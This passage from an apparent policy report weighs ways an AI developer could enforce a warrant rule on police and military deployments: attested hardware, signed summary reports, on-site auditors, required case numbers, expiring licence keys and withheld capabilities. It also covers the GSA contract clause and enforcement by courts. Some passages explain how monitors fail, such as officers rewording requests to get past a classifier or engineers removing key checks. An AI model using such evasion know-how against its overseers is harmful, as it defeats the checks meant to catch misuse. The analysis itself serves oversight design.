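The loss of speed depends mostly on configuration. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their output, while those on standard settings lost 30–40%. A service that needs 100 machines without the protection would need about 103 with it at a 3% loss, but 154 at a 35% loss. Both authors work at Confidential.ai and may have a commercial interest in a low figure, and they did not test whether the protection works. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a loss of under 7% for a small model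 and almost none for a larger one.

The system that Jin and colleagues built increased response times by about a third. It also needed a rented machine that cost 18 times as much as an ordinary one, although the difference was only 18 cents an hour.

Ansari's earlier taxonomy, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026), rated this approach as needing more research, partly because protected AI chips could not yet work together on one model. Asad and Grunseid have since tested eight linked chips, which removes that obstacle, at least within a single machine. In September, Ansari estimated that attested use of models was two or three years away. The hardware was on sale, but none of the four large providers in the study offered it through its model service.

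A zero-knowledge proof can show mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without anyone having to trust a chip maker. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, using such proofs slows the model by several orders of magnitude. At a thousandfold slowdown, a two-second answer would take about 33 minutes.

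The same hardware can also prevent the developer from reading users' data. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes processing customers' encrypted data so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts private clouds in which the provider couldn't read users' requests even under a subpoena. An assessor who hears that a deployment uses "confidential computing" should therefore ask which programs run inside the protected area and what data they send out.

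### Summary reports without content

A monitoring program on the police network could be set up to report only totals. One month's report might list 4,000 requests, including 60 that the classifier labeled as tracking a person, and state that 9 of those 60 had no case number. An employee would check that the file contained nothing secret and carry it out on a disk. If the hardware signed the report, the agency couldn't change the figures without being detected. The agency could still withhold the report, but the developer would notice it was missing.

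Claude Gov already calculates risk scores that Anthropic never receives. A monthly total would give Anthropic some evidence about a network where it now has none, though not enough to establish a breach. Nine tracking requests without a case number, for example, could be violations or clerical errors. But Anthropic would have a reason to ask about them, and the agency would have to explain a specific number.

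Even totals can reveal secrets. If tracking requests tripled in a week, a reader could guess that a large investigation had started. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that a new standard clause from the US General Services Administration (GSA) defines "Government Usage Context" to include records that, taken together, support a material inference about an agency's non-public workloads or methods. A monthly count could fit that definition, so a federal contractor should find out whether it may send one to the developer.

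The agency could round the figures or delay them by three months. Rounding might hide a few breaches, and a delay would make it less likely that breaches would be stopped in time.

### An auditor inside the isolated network

An independent auditor could work on the agency's premises with access to the request log, the case files and the warrants. The auditor would tell the developer only whether the agency had broken the rule. P(seen) would rise because somebody outside the agency's chain of command could read the requests, and P(recognised) would rise because that person could also check them against the case files and warrants. The auditor could ask the court whether a warrant number was valid, which the developer couldn't determine even with the whole log.

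The work need not take much time. If each of the 60 flagged requests took half an hour to check against a case file, the auditor would need 30 hours a month. But the classified service in the earlier example, with 100 flags a day, would need about 50 hours of checking a day, or seven full-time auditors with clearances for the right programmes.

Keeping the auditor independent is harder. An auditor has a reason to find few problems if the agency pays them and can dismiss them, but if the developer pays, officers may treat the auditor as the developer's informant. Ansari recommends learning from aviation, where airlines, regulators and accident investigators are separate institutions. Without that separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators politicise them. A court or a city's inspector could appoint the police auditor, and the contract could fix the fee in advance.

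OpenAI's cleared engineers at the Pentagon are not independent auditors, because OpenAI employs them. No developer appears to have announced one for a military or police network.

An auditor also tends to find breaches late. One who visits monthly might discover a week of unlawful tracking only after the officers have finished, so an auditor is less likely to stop a breach in time than a classifier that can block requests.

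### Required case numbers

The police software could block a location search until the officer enters a case number and a warrant number. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out that adding a rule to a model's instructions doesn't supply the facts needed to apply it. The paper recommends that the model do the task while a separate program with access to the organisation's records handles compliance.

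The field is useful only if that program checks it. An officer can type a row of zeros or copy a number from another case. Matching the number against the court's register would catch the zeros, and comparing the name on the warrant with the person in the search would catch most copied numbers. On an isolated network, someone would have to bring in an updated register every day or so.

The form also needs an emergency option, because US police are sometimes allowed to act without a warrant, for example to find a kidnapped child. An officer who wants to avoid the rule will probably use that option, so an auditor should read every search that uses it.

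Requiring a number for each search changes the evidence even if the system doesn't check the number. An officer making an unlawful search, which would otherwise look like any other, has to enter a false number under their own login. That is much harder to explain later as a misunderstanding.

The tools to build this form exist. According to Ansari, the four large providers already let customers define the inputs a model must supply when it uses another program. Connecting the form to a court's records would probably take more work than building it.

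### Licences that expire unless renewed

A developer could supply the model with a key that works for 90 days. On an isolated network, someone would carry in a new key before the old one expired. If the developer stopped issuing keys, the model would stop working when the last one expired, even with no connection to the outside.

If the developer learns of a breach at a random point in the 90 days, the agency can keep using the model for another 45 days on average. A seven-day key would cut the average to three and a half days but would need 52 renewals a year instead of four. If each renewal has a 1% chance of arriving late, the chance of at least one outage in a year rises from about 4% to 41%.

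An expiring key alone leaves P(seen) at 0, but the developer could renew the key only after receiving the signed monthly report or a statement from the auditor. An agency that withheld the evidence would then lose access to the model.

For decades, ordinary software has used keys that expire, but a customer with capable engineers can often remove the check for a valid key. To prevent this, the developer would have to encrypt the weights and rely on protected hardware to enforce the expiry date. Shevlane describes similar calls to build locks into machines that print DNA, because the machines are spreading beyond the laboratories that screen customers' orders.

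A missed renewal could interrupt an urgent police search. An expiring key would also create the dependence that the Pentagon accused Anthropic of seeking. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a supplier that insisted on such a key would risk exclusion.

### Withholding what nobody can monitor

A developer that can't monitor a deployment can leave some abilities out of it. Shevlane's example is a Google image service that recognized only the faces of a particular set of celebrities, and only for customers Google approved. A police agency couldn't have used it to identify an ordinary resident, even with a warrant.

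This reduces the number of breaches to catch without raising any factor in the formula. Preventing breaches may be more reliable than catching them. Similarly, Anthropic offers its most capable models only to customers that accept data retention or have an exemption.

Removing an ability works better for specialised abilities than for general ones. A developer can leave out a face-matching program, but tracking someone through a table of phone locations takes little more than reading the table and comparing times. A police agency needs the same ability to check an alibi. Removing it would make the model nearly useless for police work, and the agency could then download an open model with no restrictions.

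### The police agency in numbers

The figures below are invented, but they show how the changes combine.

| Arrangement | P(seen) | P(recognised) | P(stopped in time) | Chance that a breach is stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated network, no changes | 0 | Any | Any | 0 |
| Developer's own cloud | 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Developer's own cloud, with case numbers and audits | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.54 |
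| Auditor inside the isolated network | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.27 |

The developer receives every request on its own cloud but recognises only one in five unlawful searches, because the text rarely shows whether a warrant exists. Requiring case numbers and auditing them triples the result to 0.54, although the developer receives the same number of requests as before.

The auditor on the isolated network misses some requests and acts more slowly, but still stops more breaches than the developer does on its cloud without case numbers. This holds as long as the auditor recognises more than a third of the breaches, since 0.9 × 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.18. So moving a customer to the developer's cloud isn't always the best way to enforce a rule. Sending someone to read the agency's files may be better if that is where the evidence is.

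Low chances add up when an agency breaks a rule repeatedly. If each of ten independent breaches has an 18% chance of being stopped, the chance of stopping at least one is:

1 − 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

On the isolated network with no changes, the chance of detecting at least one of ten breaches is 1 − 1¹⁰ = 0, and it would still be 0 with a thousand breaches. Raising the chance of detecting each breach from 0 to a small value can therefore matter more than a similar improvement elsewhere, particularly if one discovery leads an investigator to look at the rest.

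Even with an 86% chance of stopping at least one of the ten searches, the developer would stop fewer than two on average, so about eight residents would still be tracked unlawfully. The 86% also assumes that the breaches are independent, which they may not be. If an officer finds wording that gets past the classifier, the same wording will probably work all ten times, and the chance of stopping any of the searches could be little better than 18%.

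### Ansari's ratings of twenty mechanisms

Ansari's September 2026 study, *Beyond Training*, compares a wider range of methods: six for monitoring use, seven for verifying what a system did and seven for enforcing limits. Ansari rated each on a four-point scale. The highest rating means that a major provider already runs the technology commercially, and the lowest means that the idea exists only in academic papers. Ansari relied mainly on documentation that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published by May 2026, and surveyed AWS less thoroughly. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

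Fifteen of the twenty got the top rating, including account identification, output filters and rate limits. Two, including attested hardware, were in the next group, two more needed perhaps five to ten years of research, and one was speculative. Reporting capability test results got the top rating only because developers publish their own results. No provider supplied results that an outsider could verify cryptographically.

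Ansari then asked which adversaries each mechanism would work against, including the deployer (whoever runs the model). Nine of the twenty mechanisms were adequate against a deployer with low capability, two against one with medium capability, and none against a state. The three that offered partial protection against a state were attested hardware, signed records of a model's tool calls, and rate limits. A state can run a model on its own machines, out of reach of the provider's filters and meters, and might compromise the keys that attestation depends on.

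A city police department probably belongs in one of the lower-capability groups, so the ratings are more encouraging for the police example than for the Pentagon. But Ansari rated only attested hardware and signed tool calls as adequate against a medium-capability deployer, and the hardware rating was based on the assumption that providers would soon offer it.

One person assigned all the ratings. A second rater checked the maturity ratings for seven of the twenty, chosen at random, and agreed exactly on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. The weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and counts near misses as partial agreement, was 0.74. The unweighted kappa, which counts only exact matches, was 0.53. Ansari warns that changing a single rating would move the weighted kappa by about 0.13.

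Seven mechanisms is a very small sample. Two raters who agree on only half of all such mechanisms would still agree on at least five out of seven about 23% of the time. One of the two disagreements concerned signed tool calls, which Ansari considers the most robust mechanism. Ansari also confirmed the providers' features by keyword search instead of reading their documentation in full. The AWS guide alone is about 4,800 pages long.

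Nobody re-rated the judgements about adversaries, so the finding about states depends on one person's assessment. That finding is still credible because it follows from who controls the machines and doesn't depend on fine distinctions between ratings. The count of fifteen is less certain.

### The power to watch and to cut off

Every change that helps a developer enforce the warrant rule also gives somebody power over the police agency. A classifier that looks for unlawful tracking has to process data from lawful investigations as well. A developer that can stop an abuse by withholding a key can also shut down a murder inquiry, and the software will stop working whether the developer withheld the key over a breach, a price dispute or a change of management.

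The agency can reasonably object that it answers to the courts and the city council, and that nobody elected the developer. If the developer's reviewers can open requests, they will learn whom the police suspect, and so might anyone who hacks the developer's systems. The agency may also have planned its staffing around the model, so the developer could put strong pressure on it by threatening to withdraw the model, even without ever doing so.

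The developer replies that it knows its model's weaknesses and that the public will blame it for abuses. It also needs a way to enforce the contract that the agency signed. But a developer that can see how its model is used can also be held responsible for that use. Families sued OpenAI over an account that its staff had reviewed before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Similarly, a resident whom the police tracked unlawfully might ask why the developer had the request and did nothing. Some developers may therefore prefer not to see what their customers do.

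Monitoring can both help and harm residents. They didn't sign the contract, usually can't enforce it and may never learn that the police tracked them, so they benefit if somebody checks that it is followed. But the monitored requests contain records of their movements, and each additional company that stores those requests can lose or misuse them. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications, which the law usually treats more strictly than financial reporting.

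A contract can reduce the conflict by dividing these powers. The auditor could read the requests while the developer received only a verdict. Attestation would let the agency confirm that the monitoring program sent out only totals, if the developer let the agency inspect the code. The contract could also require both the developer and an outside body, such as a judge, to agree before a key was withheld. That would protect the agency from a developer acting alone, but if the outside body took two weeks to decide, the tracking could continue during that time.

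Using a neutral auditor won't satisfy a buyer that rejects any outside limit on lawful use. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic was about who makes military decisions, and the auditor would still be enforcing Anthropic's rule.

### The federal contract clause of October 2026

GSA's new clause settles part of this conflict in the government's favour, though less than GSA first proposed. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" and included the ban on policy-based refusals that Tillipman described. The law firm Jenner & Block's analysis, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, reports that the June draft removed both provisions and limited the licence to the purposes defined in the contract.

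The clause took effect on October 19. Will (2026) writes in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause applies when the government buys AI, and that contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts. It is a temporary departure from GSA's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. Neither Will nor Wiley mentions the return of the two provisions from March.

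Several other provisions affect enforcement. According to Wiley's analysis, the clause takes precedence, within limits, over a contractor's conflicting policies and terms of service. A usage policy that lets the developer store and read requests might conflict with a clause about protecting government data, though a ban on warrantless tracking doesn't obviously do so. The clause lets service providers reach government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. A developer would say it has to monitor for breaches to perform the contract, and an agency could reply that the model answers questions well without monitoring.

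The government may also test the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and may suspend its use "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the problem. Will does not describe a matching right for the supplier to suspend the agency.

Contractors must report certain changes within seven days, including any that materially weaken a model's safeguards or degrade its performance. A stricter classifier that blocked lawful searches might count as degrading performance, so a developer that tightened enforcement this way could have to report it to the customer.

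The clause covers GSA's contracts and would not ordinarily apply to a city police department. Anyone assessing a federal deployment should ask for the version in its contract, because the March, June and October texts differ on the points that determine whether a supplier can enforce its own rules.

### Leaving enforcement to law and courts

There is a strong argument that the developer shouldn't enforce the warrant rule at all. By law, judges decide when the police may track someone. A court can exclude evidence, award damages and hear both sides, none of which a developer can do. The law also applies whichever model the agency uses, including one it downloaded, and doesn't change when a company rewrites its policy.

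But courts need evidence too. If officers track a resident, learn nothing useful and never bring a charge, no defence lawyer will see the request log. Because the agency's network is isolated, neither judges nor the developer will learn of the breach. Courts also can't enforce a rule that is stricter than the law, such as a supplier's ban on analysing location data that the police may lawfully buy.

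A legislature could supply the missing evidence by requiring case numbers, tamper-proof logs and outside audits for any model that the police use. The developer then wouldn't need to read the requests or hold a key. Ansari identifies seven mechanisms that a national regulator could require directly, including customer identification, output filtering and a means of suspending access, and ten that cloud companies could impose on traffic passing through their systems. Developers acting together without legal backing have only one strong option, which is to publish their models' reasoning.

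Such a law would work best where the body that makes the rules is separate from the one that runs the model. A state legislature can require audits of a city's police, and a judge can order the police to produce the logs. With a national military, much of the evidence is secret, and the department that runs the model also writes some of the policies that limit its use. Outside enforcement would therefore depend on legislators and judges who have clearance to see the evidence and are willing to examine it.
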